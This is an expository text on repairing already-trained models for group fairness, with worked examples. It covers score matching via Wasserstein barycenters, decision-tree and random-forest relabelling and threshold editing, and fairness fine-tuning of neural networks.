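The Wasserstein-1 distance, written W₁, measures how far apart two groups' score distributions are. If the members of each group are ranked from lowest score to highest, W₁ is the average difference between the scores of people who hold the same rank. When W₁ is zero, the groups have the same distribution of scores, and every threshold approves the same share of each group.

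To bring the distance to zero, replace each person's score with the average of the scores found at that rank in the two groups. For two groups of equal size:

| Rank | Group 0, old score | Group 1, old score | New score for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Highest | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the lender used to approve one of three people in group 0 and two of three in group 1. Now it approves two of three in each group, and at a threshold of 0.6 it would approve one of three in each.

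The general formula is

g(x, a) = Σ_b w_b Q_b(F_a(f(x, a)))

Here f(x, a) is the old score, and F_a gives its rank, the share of group a with that score or a lower one. Q_b gives the score at that rank in group b, and the weight w_b is group b's share of the population. The lowest scorer in group 0 has rank F₀(0.2) = 1/3. The scores at that rank are 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so the new score is ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.3. If group 1 made up three quarters of the population, the new scores would be 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, closer to group 1's old scores.

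Chzhen, Denis and colleagues derived this formula in *Fair regression with Wasserstein barycenters* (2020). Regression means predicting a quantity, such as a salary or an exam mark, rather than a yes or no. They proved that if f is the best possible predictor, g has the lowest mean squared error of any predictor whose outputs follow the same distribution in every group.

The reasoning is short. The best possible f is the true average of Y for people with given features in a given group. Any other predictor g has a mean squared error equal to f's own plus the average of (f − g)², so the task is to move the predictions as little as possible, counting squared distances. Whatever common distribution one chooses, the cheapest way to get there keeps everybody in a group in the same order. What remains is to choose, at each rank, a single value q that minimizes Σ_b w_b (Q_b − q)², and that value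 is the weighted average. (The resulting distribution is the "barycenter" in the title, a kind of average of distributions.)

In the example, every score moves by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the mean squared error. Raising only group 0's scores to match group 1's would move half the scores by 0.2 and add 0.02.

Chzhen and colleagues conclude from their experiments that error grew by a smaller percentage than unfairness shrank. This comparison is less informative than it sounds because the percentages measure changes in different quantities. A method that reduced unfairness by 90 percent but increased error by 60 percent would also fit that description, and few hospitals or banks would accept it.

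The proof also leaves several practical problems open. Real models aren't the best possible predictor, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The ranks are estimated from a sample, so they are rough when a group is small. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, ranks estimated from 100 people are accurate to within about 0.14 with 95 percent confidence, so a group's approval rate among future applicants could miss its target by as much as 14 percentage points. With 10,000 people, the margin is about 1.4 points. Tied scores have no order, so a model that gives many people the same score needs random tie-breaking.

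The matched scores are also no longer probabilities. Before the change, a person in group 0 and a person in group 1 who both scored 0.4 were supposed to be equally likely to repay. Afterwards, their scores are 0.5 and 0.3. The method doesn't use the true labels, so it provides only statistical parity, which conflicts with equalized odds as described in the first section.

### Transforming scores or changing the model

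Computing g requires only the old scores, a sample of scores from each group, and the group of the person being scored, not the parameters of f. Score matching is therefore post-processing by the definitions used here, although Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, list Chzhen and colleagues' method among the corrections to trained classifiers that Savani and colleagues called intra-processing. Score matching also weakens one of Savani and colleagues' arguments for intra-processing, that it suits models which predict a continuous quantity, because score matching suits them too and takes much less computation.

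In a linear regression, however, the same correction can sometimes go straight into the parameters. Suppose the model is

f(x, a) = k + w·x + ma

with a constant k, feature weights w, and a weight m for belonging to group 1. If this model produced the scores in the table, adding 0.1 to k and subtracting 0.2 from m would raise everyone in group 0 by 0.1 and lower everyone in group 1 by 0.1. The new scores would be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, as before. This works because the two distributions have the same shape and differ only by a shift. If one group's scores were also more spread out, the engineer would have to give the groups separate feature weights, and if the shapes differed in some other way, no linear model could reproduce the matched scores exactly.

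The edited regression and the transformed scores give each person the same prediction, yet the first is intra-processing and the second is post-processing. As with naive Bayes, we can learn how someone made the correction from the label, but little about how the correction treats people. A parameter edit makes a practical difference only when it changes how the model uses the features.

Another option is to change the features themselves. Allgood and colleagues describe a pre-processing method by Feldman and others that ranks people within their own group on each numerical column of the training data, then replaces each value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. To handle small groups, it uses only as many ranks as the smallest group has members. In simulations, *A Central Limit Theorem for Lp transportation cost with applications to Fairness Assessment in Machine Learning*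 (2018) moved two groups' features towards a common distribution in stages. As the distance between the groups' outputs shrank, it became harder to guess a person's group from the outcome.

### Adding the distance to logistic regression

Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, use the distance between score distributions in two ways. One is to transform a finished model's scores, as above. The other puts the distance into the objective of a logistic regression, so that gradient descent reduces it by changing the weights:

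J(θ) = L(θ) + β W₁(θ)

L is the logistic loss, which measures how badly the scores fit the labels, and β sets the weight given to the gap between groups.

W₁ can serve as a penalty because it changes smoothly as the scores move, except where two people of the same rank swap places. It also equals the expected gap in approval rates for a threshold picked at random between 0 and 1. For the scores in the table, the gap is one third at every threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 and zero elsewhere, which averages to 0.2. This matches the 0.2 difference in scores between people of the same rank.

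To see how the weights move, suppose those six scores come from a logistic regression in which one feature, x₂, is 1 for everyone in group 1 and 0 for everyone in group 0. The slope of a logistic score s with respect to a weight is s(1 − s) times the feature's value. For the weight of x₂, only group 1 contributes, so the slope of the distance is

(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2)/3 ≈ 0.21

If we ignore the logistic loss and set β = 1, a step of size 1 lowers that weight by 0.21. Group 1's scores fall from 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.76, group 0's scores don't change, and the distance drops from 0.20 to 0.15. The model's constant doesn't change, because its effects on the two groups cancel. The procedure then ranks everyone again and takes another step, repeating until any further reduction in the distance would raise the logistic loss too much.

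Unlike the naive Bayes edit, this correction lowers the weight of x₂ for everyone, so it also affects a new applicant from group 0 who has x₂ = 1, as in the example of the eight applicants. If the protected attribute isn't one of the features, the finished model doesn't need it to make a decision.

The penalty usually reduces the distance without removing it, and even a small distance can leave a large gap in approval rates. If everyone in group 0 scored 0.49 and everyone in group 1 scored 0.51, W₁ would be only 0.02, but a lender with a threshold of 0.5 would reject all of group 0 and approve all of group 1. So anyone who uses the penalty still has to check the approval rates at the threshold they will apply. This is a milder form of Kamishima and colleagues' point about actual decisions.

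As with the algorithm that Savani and colleagues converted, training with this penalty counts as intra-processing only if it starts from trained weights. For plain logistic regression, the starting point wouldn't matter because the loss has a single minimum, which a long enough run reaches from anywhere. The penalty can create several local minima, so the original weights may influence where the run ends.

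Lacking the original data is a better reason to start from a trained logistic regression than saving computing time, since retraining one on a dataset the size of Adult takes seconds. But a bank's own validation data may be much smaller than the original training set, and with many features, a long run could refit the model to a few hundred local customers. Taking small steps, stopping early and keeping a separate set of cases for the final check all reduce that risk.

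## How can a trained decision tree or random forest be repaired?

A decision tree sorts people through a series of branches. Each branch tests one feature against a threshold, for instance whether an applicant has spent at least five years in the same job. The answer leads either to another branch or to a leaf, which holds the decision. Training builds the tree from the top down. At each branch it picks the test that best separates positive from negative records, and it gives each leaf the label that most of its records have. Unlike logistic regression, a tree has no weights to adjust in small steps, but an engineer can repair a finished tree by changing leaf labels, moving thresholds or adding branches.

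Suppose a lender's tree first checks whether an applicant earns at least $40,000. It then checks higher earners' years in the job and lower earners' savings. The lender runs the tree on 100 people from each group.

| Leaf | Who reaches it | Decision | Group 1 | Group 0 | Truly qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Higher earners, five or more years in the job | Approve | 40 | 10 | 35 of 50 |
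| L2 | Higher earners, under five years | Reject | 10 | 30 | 18 of 40 |
| L3 | Lower earners, savings of $10,000 or more | Approve | 20 | 20 | 24 of 40 |
| L4 | Lower earners, smaller savings | Reject | 30 | 40 | 14 of 70 |

The tree approves 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 0, a gap of 0.30 in approval rates. It classifies 137 of the 200 people correctly, an accuracy of 0.685.

### Relabelling the leaves

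The simplest repair is to flip the labels of a few leaves. Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) proposed it in *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, and they class it as post-processing even though it changes the tree itself. For each leaf, the engineer works out two quantities:

accuracy lost = |positives in the leaf − negatives in the leaf| / everyone

gap removed = ±(share of group 1 in the leaf − share of group 0 in the leaf)

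The sign is plus for a leaf that approves and minus for a leaf that rejects. The rule is to flip the leaf that reduces the gap most per unit of accuracy lost, then repeat until the gap reaches the target. Flipping a leaf can't raise accuracy on the training data, because every leaf starts with its majority label.

L2 holds 30 percent of group 0 and 10 percent of group 1, so approving everyone in it would cut the gap by 0.20. The lender would then be right about 18 of these people instead of 22, which would lower accuracy by 4/200 = 0.02, so the ratio of gap reduction to accuracy loss is 10. Flipping L1 would cut the gap by 0.30 and accuracy by 0.10, a ratio of 3. L4 has a ratio of about 0.5, and flipping L3 wouldn't change the gap. The rule therefore flips L2 first, which leaves a gap of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.665.

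L1 and L2 now both approve, so the question about years in the job no longer affects the decision and the lender can delete it. Bagriacik and Otero (2025) repair trees through this kind of deletion, with a method they call fairness-guided pruning. Pruning replaces a branch and everything below it with a single leaf, and they consider both fairness and error rates when choosing which branches to replace. If the lender prunes the question about years in the job, the merged leaf holds 90 people, 53 of whom are qualified, so its majority label is "approve". The decisions are the same as after flipping L2, but the tree is smaller.

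If the lender's target is a gap of 0.05, flipping L2 isn't enough. The leaf with the next best ratio is L1, and after flipping it as well, the tree approves only the people in L2 and L3. These are 30 people in group 1 and 50 in group 0, so the gap is 0.20 in the other direction, and accuracy has fallen by 0.12 in total. Flipping L1 alone would have closed the gap completely and lowered accuracy by 0.10. The greedy rule does worse on both measures because it never undoes its first flip.

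Finding the best set of leaves is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity. Suppose the lender has flipped every leaf that reduces the gap and now chooses which to flip back. Flipping a leaf back restores some accuracy (its value) but also some of the gap (its weight), and the gap must stay within the target (the capacity). With four leaves the lender can try all 16 combinations, but with 100 leaves there are about 10³⁰. The greedy shortcut takes almost no time, and its accuracy loss exceeds the smallest possible loss by at most the loss from the last leaf flipped, which is usually very little in a tree with many small leaves.

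Neither solution accounts for who gains and who loses. Flipping L2 gives loans to 40 more people, while flipping L1 takes loans away from 50. Of those 50, 35 would have repaid, and 10 belong to the group the repair is supposed to help.

### Relabelling compared with fair splitting

Kamiran and colleagues tried relabelling alongside an in-processing method that changes the rule for choosing the tree's questions. The usual rule favours questions that separate high earners from low earners, and theirs also penalises questions that separate men from women well.

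On the Adult data, an ordinary tree had a gap of 16.65 percentage points between men and women and an accuracy of 86.01 percent, although it didn't use sex to make predictions. Fair splitting alone did not reduce the gap significantly, which Kamiran and colleagues call a surprising failure in their 2013 overview. Relabelling reduced the gap to zero, with accuracy they describe as reasonably high. Fair splitting did better on data they had already corrected, with a gap of 3.32 points and an accuracy of 84.44 percent, but the correction probably explains much of the improvement.

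One likely reason for the failure is that training evaluates each question separately, while the gap depends on all the leaves together. A later leaf can easily undo the effect of a well-chosen question near the top. Relabelling works on the finished tree, where the gap is known, and can continue until the gap is small enough on the data at hand. It also adds no questions, so the repaired tree uses an applicant's sex only if the original did.

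### Moving the thresholds

Flipping a leaf changes the decision for everyone in it, so the repair is often coarser than necessary. Kanamori and Arimura (2019), in *Fairness-aware Edit of Thresholds in a Learned Decision Tree*, change the thresholds at the branches instead.

Suppose that 25 of the 40 people in L2 have spent between three and five years in their job. Of these 25, 20 are from group 0 and 5 are from group 1, and 12 are qualified. If the lender lowers the threshold from five years to three, these people move to L1 and get loans. Group 0 then has 50 approvals and group 1 has 65, so the gap falls from 0.30 to 0.15. The lender is right about 12 of the 25 instead of 13, so accuracy falls by 0.005. The ratio of gap reduction to accuracy loss is 30, three times the ratio for flipping L2. Lowering the threshold to zero would send everyone in L2 to L1 and have the same effect as the flip.

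Choosing several thresholds together is harder, because moving one near the top of the tree changes who reaches every branch below it. Kanamori and Arimura express the task as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. For a tree, the whole-number variables can represent which of the possible thresholds each branch uses and which leaf each person reaches, and a constraint can keep the gap below a limit. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), who build fair trees from scratch in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, note that Kanamori and Arimura's method can enforce equalized odds as well as statistical parity.

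Kanamori (2022) extends the idea to other edits in his doctoral thesis, *Studies on Explainable Machine Learning Based on Integer Linear Optimization*. He worries that a tree retrained under a fairness constraint may use quite different rules from the old one. A bank that has told applicants they need five years in a job would then have to explain a new set of rules, most of them unrelated to the unfairness. Kanamori therefore looks for a fair tree as similar as possible to the original. He measures similarity by how many predictions differ and by edit distance, the amount of editing needed to turn one tree into the other. For example, lowering the job threshold to three years is a single edit that changes 25 of 200 predictions.

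If the solver finishes, its answer is provably the best one for the data and the edits allowed, which greedy leaf relabelling does not guarantee. But the solver may take too long, since solving time can grow exponentially with the number of whole-number variables. Kanamori and Arimura say that existing solvers handle the threshold problem efficiently. Editing should be easier than building an optimal fair tree from scratch. Van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović say that leading algorithms for building such trees often need several hours even on small datasets.

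### Repair with a logic solver

Software engineers have tools that search for small changes that make a faulty program meet its specification. Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2020) apply the same idea to trees in *Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests*. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a list of logical and arithmetic conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist.

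Their tool, FairRepair, uses a ratio instead of a difference. Every group's approval rate must be at least c times that of any other group, where c is a number the user chooses, such as 0.8. The user also chooses a factor α, greater than 1, that limits how many decisions the repair may change. The procedure works as follows:

1. Divide every leaf by group, so that each piece contains members of one group only.
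2. Calculate the smallest share of people whose decisions would have to change to satisfy the ratio, ignoring the shape of the tree.
3. Ask the solver to flip whole pieces so that the ratio holds and the share of changed decisions is at most α times this minimum. Among the solutions, prefer the one with the fewest flips.
4. If there is no solution, divide a piece further by another feature and ask again.
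5. If no piece can be divided any further, multiply the limit by α and repeat until a solution appears.

The lender's approval rates are 0.30 for group 0 and 0.60 for the other group, a ratio of 0.5. With c = 0.8, the smallest correction raises group 0's rate to 0.48 by changing 18 decisions. If α is 1.2, the solver may change at most 21. The most promising piece is group 0's part of L2, but its 30 people exceed that limit. The tool therefore splits the piece at three years in the job and flips the decisions for the 20 people who have been in their jobs longer. This raises group 0's approval rate to 0.50 and the ratio to 0.83. Flipping all of L2 would have changed 40 decisions.

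Zhang and colleagues prove that the procedure always finds a repair, and that it changes at most α times as many decisions as the best possible repair. The search always ends because approving everyone satisfies the ratio. The proof assumes the solver is correct and the dataset represents the population perfectly, so the guarantee doesn't extend to future applicants.

In tests on Adult and the German credit data, the repaired models met the required ratio in every setting. Repairing a tree with about 5,000 leaves and 45,000 records took under five minutes on a 28-core server. None of the single trees needed step 4, so flipping existing paths was enough. Jo and colleagues describe the method as path flipping. An earlier repair tool, DIGITS, took ten minutes on Adult and changed 9.8 percent of decisions to meet a ratio of 0.85, while FairRepair changed 6.2 percent to meet a stricter ratio of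 0.9. Zhang and colleagues caution that the two aren't directly comparable, partly because the DIGITS trees used at most three features.

The accuracy figures are less convincing. On Adult, accuracy fell from 96.3 to 90.5 percent when the tool brought the ratio between women and men to 0.95, and to 94.8 percent for race. But 96.3 percent is about ten points higher than the ordinary tree of Kamiran and colleagues achieved on the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained and repaired their trees on the same data, and a tree with one leaf for every nine records can memorise much of its training data. The 96.3 percent was almost certainly measured on that data, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a repair would lose on new people.

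The repair on Adult raised women's rate of favourable predictions from 11.3 to 29.3 percent and left men's almost unchanged, at 30.9 percent. This is partly because women make up only a third of the records, so raising their rate changes fewer decisions than lowering men's. Changing few decisions is a reasonable goal, but if the disadvantaged group were the large majority, a repair with that goal could close the gap by taking favourable predictions away from the minority.

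### When the repaired tree asks for the group

FairRepair divides the leaves by group before flipping them, so the repaired tree may need an applicant's group as an input even if the original didn't. The lender's new tree approves a higher earner from group 0 after three years in the job but requires five years from group 1. These group thresholds raise the same legal problems in hiring and lending as group thresholds applied to a score.

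Zhang and colleagues defend the design with an example in which 80 percent of men have one level of education and 80 percent of women have another. To avoid a large gap between men and women, a tree that splits only on education has to approve everyone or no one. Separate rules for men and women avoid this problem. But real applicants have more than one feature, and the threshold example shows that a lender can sometimes halve a gap by applying the same rule to everyone.

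The paper's appendix also explains how to repair a tree for a different fairness standard. Under this standard, two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute should get the same decision. The lender's new tree fails this standard. Trees repaired by leaf relabelling or threshold editing meet it, as long as the original tree didn't use the protected attribute.

### Forests and boosted trees

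A random forest trains many trees on different random samples of the data and takes a majority vote. It is harder to repair than a single tree, because flipping a leaf changes someone's decision only if the vote was close. If 20 of 30 trees approve an applicant, flipping the applicant's leaf in one tree leaves 19 approvals and the same result. The effect of a flip therefore depends on the other trees, so the ratios calculated for a single tree are only a rough guide.

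Abebe, Lucchese and Orlando (2022), in *EiFFFeL*, nevertheless use those ratios. Their algorithm picks the tree with the largest gap, changes it, and checks the whole forest again. It stops when the forest's gap is small enough or the accuracy loss reaches a limit. One version flips only the best leaf each time, and the other flips all the useful leaves in the chosen tree at once. (The printed formula has a sign error that would exclude the useful leaves. The results suggest that the experiments used the right sign.)

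With a target gap of 0.01 and no limit on accuracy loss, the test results were as follows.

| Dataset | Original accuracy and gap | Best leaf each time | All useful leaves in a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | 0.85 and 0.20 | 0.81 and 0.00 | 0.81 and 0.01 |
| Bank Marketing, by age | 0.82 and 0.18 | 0.72 and 0.03 | 0.75 and 0.01 |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.69 and 0.30 | 0.64 and 0.04 | 0.44 and 0.01 |

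On COMPAS, flipping all the useful leaves produced a forest that was wrong more often than right. The lender's tree suggests why, since flipping L1, L2 and L4 together would reverse its gap of 0.30 and lower its accuracy from 0.685 to 0.355. In general, flipping every leaf that contributes to a tree's gap either closes the gap or reverses it. A few trees with reversed gaps can offset the others in the forest's vote, but this adds many wrong votes.

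Less ambitious targets sacrificed much less accuracy. On Adult, flipping single leaves cut the gap from 0.20 to 0.08 and lowered accuracy by one percentage point. A repair can also miss its target on new data, since the algorithm measures the gap on training records. On COMPAS, a target of 0.05 gave a gap of 0.08 on the test set.

Abebe and colleagues also tried forests grown with fair splitting and generally advise against it, which agrees with the earlier finding for single trees. The exception was COMPAS, where flipping all the useful leaves in trees grown this way reduced the gap to 0.09 with an accuracy of 0.68, only one percentage point below the original.

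Their comparison with post-processing is weaker. They leave one method out of their charts because its results were "always worse", but on Bank Marketing it cut the gap to 0.04 with no loss of accuracy. Neither version of leaf flipping came close to that. The code they link to for the omitted method implements calibrated equalized odds, which isn't designed to equalize approval rates. The Bank Marketing figures are also odd because the accuracy of 0.82 is below the 0.88 that a classifier would get on the full dataset by always predicting "no".

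FairRepair handles the voting problem by writing the majority vote into the solver's conditions. Thirty trees with thousands of leaves each have an enormous number of possible leaf combinations, so the tool considers only those that contain at least one real record. If flipping whole leaves doesn't work, it adds new branches to just enough trees to overturn the vote for particular people. In the tests, this increased the size of the trees by less than 5 percent. Repairing a forest on the full Adult data took up to 30 minutes on average for 30 trees and up to 90 minutes for 100 trees.

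Boosted trees need a different kind of repair because their leaves hold numbers instead of labels, so there is no label to flip. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the ones before it, and the model adds up one number from each tree to get a score. Changing a leaf's number moves the scores of everyone in that leaf by the same amount, which affects only the decisions of people close to the threshold. Abebe and colleagues leave boosting to future work, and Zhang and colleagues built their tool for single trees and forests.

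The methods for logistic regression might also work for boosted models. If an engineer keeps all the questions in a boosted model fixed, its score is the sum of the values of the leaves a person reaches, like the score of a logistic regression whose features record those leaves. Gradient descent could then adjust the leaf values with a penalty on the distance between the groups' score distributions, as described in the previous section. Overfitting would be a greater danger than in logistic regression, though, because a model of 500 trees with 30 leaves each has 15,000 values to adjust.

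## How can a trained neural network be retuned to be fairer?

A neural network is easier to adjust gradually than a decision tree, because it consists entirely of numbers that an engineer can raise or lower slightly. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces the score. The hard part is deciding which weights to change, because there are so many and no single weight corresponds to sex or race. The networks that Savani and colleagues used for tabular data have over 10,000 weights, and ResNet-18, a standard image network, has about 11 million.

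### Random changes

The simplest of Savani and colleagues' algorithms, random perturbation, makes no attempt to find the responsible weights. It works as follows:

1. Multiply every weight in the trained network by its own random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1.
2. Find the decision threshold that gives the highest φ on the validation data. (φ is the balanced accuracy if the bias is within the tolerance, and 0 otherwise.)
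3. Keep the new weights and threshold if φ is higher than in any earlier attempt.
4. Return to the original weights and try again.

About two thirds of the weights change by less than 10 percent in each attempt, and almost none change sign. Since every attempt starts from the original weights, the search stays close to the trained network.

Retuning may work partly because networks can be equally accurate but differ a lot in bias. Savani and colleagues trained the same network on Bank Marketing from ten random starting points. Across the runs, the standard deviation was 0.002 for accuracy and 0.051 for equal opportunity difference. This makes it worth trying a search for fairer settings that takes little compute, though it doesn't prove that such settings lie close to any particular trained network.

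The search is much less likely to work when one weight causes the whole gap. The earlier model with eight applicants added x₁ and x₂, and x₂ was 1 for everyone in group 1. Unless the weight of x₂ falls below half the weight of x₁, the only thresholds that equalize the approval rates are those that approve or reject everyone. Noise of this size would produce such weights about once in 250,000 attempts.

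Changing the threshold in step 2 can also narrow a gap. At the extreme, a threshold of 1 rejects everybody, which closes the gap and gives a φ of 0.5, so the search can always fall back on a useless classifier. Running step 2 alone with the original weights would be a good check on random perturbation, because it would show how much the noise adds.

Layer-wise optimization, the second algorithm, adjusts one layer at a time and leaves the others at their original weights. After each attempt, it uses the results so far to fit a set of boosted regression trees, which predict φ for untried weights and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries weights with a high predicted score or a high uncertainty. After going through every layer, it keeps only the best single result, so the final network differs from the original in just one layer. Savani and colleagues say that searching all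 the layers together would be more powerful than random perturbation but would take too much computation to be practical. Even one layer of 32 units fed by another 32 has 1,024 weights, and testing each set of weights means running the validation data through the network again.

### A critic that predicts bias

Gradient descent can adjust thousands of weights at once, but it needs a slope, and φ has none. Savani and colleagues' third algorithm, adversarial fine-tuning, gets a slope from a second neural network, the critic. For a batch of people, the critic takes the numbers that the main network computes just before its last layer and returns a single estimate of the bias in that batch. The critic is a differentiable (smooth) proxy for the fairness measure, so calculus can be used to find how a small change to any earlier weight in the main network would change the estimate.

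The two networks train in turns:

1. Draw a random batch from the validation data, calculate its actual bias, and adjust the critic to bring its estimate closer. Repeat this many times.
2. Draw new batches and adjust the main network to reduce its prediction loss, multiplied by a factor that grows with the estimated bias.
3. Go back to step 1, because the critic's estimates become outdated as the main network changes. After the last round, choose the threshold with the highest φ.

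The factor in step 2 is

max{1, λ(|μ̂| − ε + δ) + 1}

where μ̂ is the critic's estimate, ε the tolerance, δ a safety margin, and λ the strictness. With ε = 0.05, δ = 0.01 and λ = 10, an estimated bias of 0.14 gives 10 × (0.14 − 0.05 + 0.01) + 1 = 2, so the loss doubles. If the estimate is 0.04 or less, the factor is 1 and the main network trains as usual.

Doubling the loss does not in itself make a network fairer. What matters is that the factor changes with the weights. By the product rule, the gradient of the doubled loss is

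2∇L + 10L∇|μ̂|

and only the second term pushes the bias down. Its strength depends on the loss L. When L is 0.5, the bias gradient counts five times, and when L is 0.01, it counts a tenth. The pressure towards fairness therefore fades as the main network fits the validation labels better. It also never reaches the last layer directly, because the critic takes its input from the layer before.

The main network can overfit those labels. Marcinkevičs and colleagues used the algorithm on a ResNet-18 trained to detect an enlarged central chest region in X-rays. Afterwards, its balanced accuracy was 0.99 on the validation images but only 0.73 on new ones. A network that has memorised every label has a true positive rate of 1 in both groups, so its equal opportunity difference is zero on the validation data, whatever the difference is for new patients. Marcinkevičs and colleagues suspect that the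 critic's large number of parameters caused the gap in accuracy. Memorisation by the main network seems at least as likely a cause, since step 2 trains it directly on the validation labels.

The critic's task is also difficult. In a batch of 64 people, half from each group and with approval rates near 50 percent, the measured statistical parity difference has a standard error of about 0.125, more than twice the tolerance. As Savani and colleagues argue, a critic that predicts the bias of random batches well must also predict the bias on the whole validation set reasonably well, but a critic that returned the same average for every batch would also have a fairly small error, and it would provide no slope. To do better, the critic has to infer each person's group from the main network's internal numbers, because it receives neither the groups nor the labels.

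### Converting a method built for training

Adversarial fine-tuning resembles an older in-processing method. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains a second model, the adversary, to predict each person's protected attribute from the main model's output. If the best possible adversary does no better than it would without that output, the output contains no information about the group, and statistical parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the output improves its predictions only by adding information about the group beyond what the label provides. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people with Y = 1.

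The main model adjusts its weights W in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

where both gradients are with respect to W, L_P is the main model's loss and L_A the adversary's. The last term makes the adversary's loss grow. The middle term, a projection, removes the part of the main model's own gradient that runs along the adversary's.

Suppose the main model has two weights, with ∇L_P = (1, 1) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). Lowering either weight improves the predictions, but lowering the first also makes people's groups easier to predict. The projection is (1, 0). With α = 0.5, the formula gives (1, 1) − (1, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 1), so the step raises the first weight and lowers the second. The predictions still improve, but less than they could have. Without the projection, the formula would give (0.5, 1), and the step would lower the first weight, which helps the adversary.

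Zhang and colleagues prove that the main model ends up fair if both models converge and the losses have a convenient shape. They acknowledge that neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. They also found training unstable, and the wrong settings quickly made it diverge. They got better results by raising α and reducing the step size as training went on.

In an artificial example from the paper, the inputs are the protected attribute r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u that is on average one point higher when r = 1. Ordinary logistic regression learned a weight of about 0.7 for each. With the adversary, the model computed its score from 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6, which subtracts the extra point that group 1 has on average in u. At a threshold of 0.5, it approves people in group 0 from u = −1 and people in group 1 from u = 0. Training has therefore produced a separate threshold on u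 for each group, with the legal problems that group thresholds bring. A lender who wants to avoid this has to leave the protected attribute out of the features.

On Adult, the adversary came close to achieving equalized odds, with both error rates nearly the same for men and women, while accuracy fell from 86.0 to 84.5 percent. But high-earning women gained almost nothing. Of the 590 women in the test data who earned more than $50,000, the ordinary model identified 325 and the fairer model 327. Of the 3,256 men who earned that much, the ordinary model identified 2,062 and the fairer model 1,840. The fairer model also wrongly assigned a high income to 313 women, up from 120 with the ordinary model.

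Zhang and colleagues trained these models from scratch. Savani and colleagues converted this method to intra-processing, since it meets both conditions for conversion described earlier. The converted version uses validation data and, like adversarial fine-tuning, alternates between training the adversary and the main network. The adversary trains first because an untrained one would push a good network in arbitrary directions.

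Conversion also leaves the method with less data. Marcinkevičs and colleagues' version of Adult has 27,133 training records and 9,044 validation records. An adversary trained on the smaller set may miss a subtle pattern that it would have learned from the larger one, and the main network can then keep that pattern.

### Using the scores as a proxy

Marcinkevičs and colleagues manage without a second network. Their method, bias gradient descent/ascent, takes the formula for a fairness measure and puts each person's score in place of the yes-or-no decision:

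proxy for statistical parity difference = average score in group 0 − average score in group 1

The proxy for equal opportunity difference is the same subtraction among people whose true label is positive. Both change smoothly with the weights.

The six people from the section on score distributions have scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 in group 0 and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in group 1. The proxy is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while the actual statistical parity difference at a threshold of 0.5 is 1/3 − 2/3 ≈ −0.33.

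Marcinkevičs and colleagues also show that the proxy is a multiple of the covariance between the score and the protected attribute, which measures how far the two rise together. With n₀ and n₁ people in the groups and n in total,

Cov(A, f) = −(n₀n₁/n²) × proxy

For the six people, the covariance is (9/36) × 0.2 = 0.05. The multiplier depends only on the group sizes, so removing the gap in average scores also removes the covariance, and vice versa. The proxy for equal opportunity has the same relation to the covariance among truly positive people. Earlier work by Zafar and others limited a similar covariance while training logistic regressions.

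Zero covariance guarantees equal averages and nothing more. As Kamishima and colleagues' work on naive Bayes showed, groups with equal average scores can still have very different approval rates. The procedure therefore uses the proxy to choose a direction and the real measure to choose the result:

1. Measure the trained network's bias on the validation data. If it is positive, the network will move down the slope of the proxy (descent), and if it is negative, up the slope (ascent).
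2. Take small steps on batches of validation data.
3. At regular intervals, find the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, then record the actual bias and balanced accuracy.
4. At the end, return the version with the least bias among those whose balanced accuracy is above a set floor.

The loss contains only the proxy, so the gradient does nothing to preserve accuracy. The direction is fixed at the start, so a long run would remove the bias and then create bias in the opposite direction. The choice in step 4 prevents both problems. Suppose three saved versions have biases of −0.12, −0.05 and 0.01 and balanced accuracies of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.66. The procedure returns the second version if the minimum balanced accuracy is set at 0.70, and the third if it is set at 0.60.

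Marcinkevičs and colleagues found that the results depend more on the floor for balanced accuracy than on any other setting. For statistical parity on the Adult dataset, they set the floor at 0.62. The original network scored 0.82, so the procedure could give up as much as 0.20. A hospital would probably start with the highest floor it could accept and lower it only if the gap between groups remained too wide.

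For statistical parity, the gradient doesn't involve the true labels, so this method can't memorise them as adversarial fine-tuning can. It can still overfit to the gap in the validation data. In a VGG-16 network, it completely closed the gap between white and Hispanic patients on about 1,000 validation images for pneumonia, but a gap of −0.08 remained on new images.

The equal opportunity proxy is also hard to use when one group has few positive cases, because it needs positive cases from both groups in every batch. In CelebA, blond men make up only 1 percent of the images, so nearly three quarters of random batches of 32 contain none. If the task is to recognise blond hair and the protected attribute is sex, the proxy cannot be computed on those batches.

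### Retraining only the last layer

That hair colour task is a common test for a different approach, which changes far fewer weights. Blond men are rare in CelebA, so a network can do well by treating a male face as evidence against blond hair. Researchers call this a spurious correlation, a pattern that holds in the training data but has nothing to do with what the label means. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on the task. It classified 94.6 percent of all test images correctly, but only 26.8 percent of those in the group where it was least accurate.

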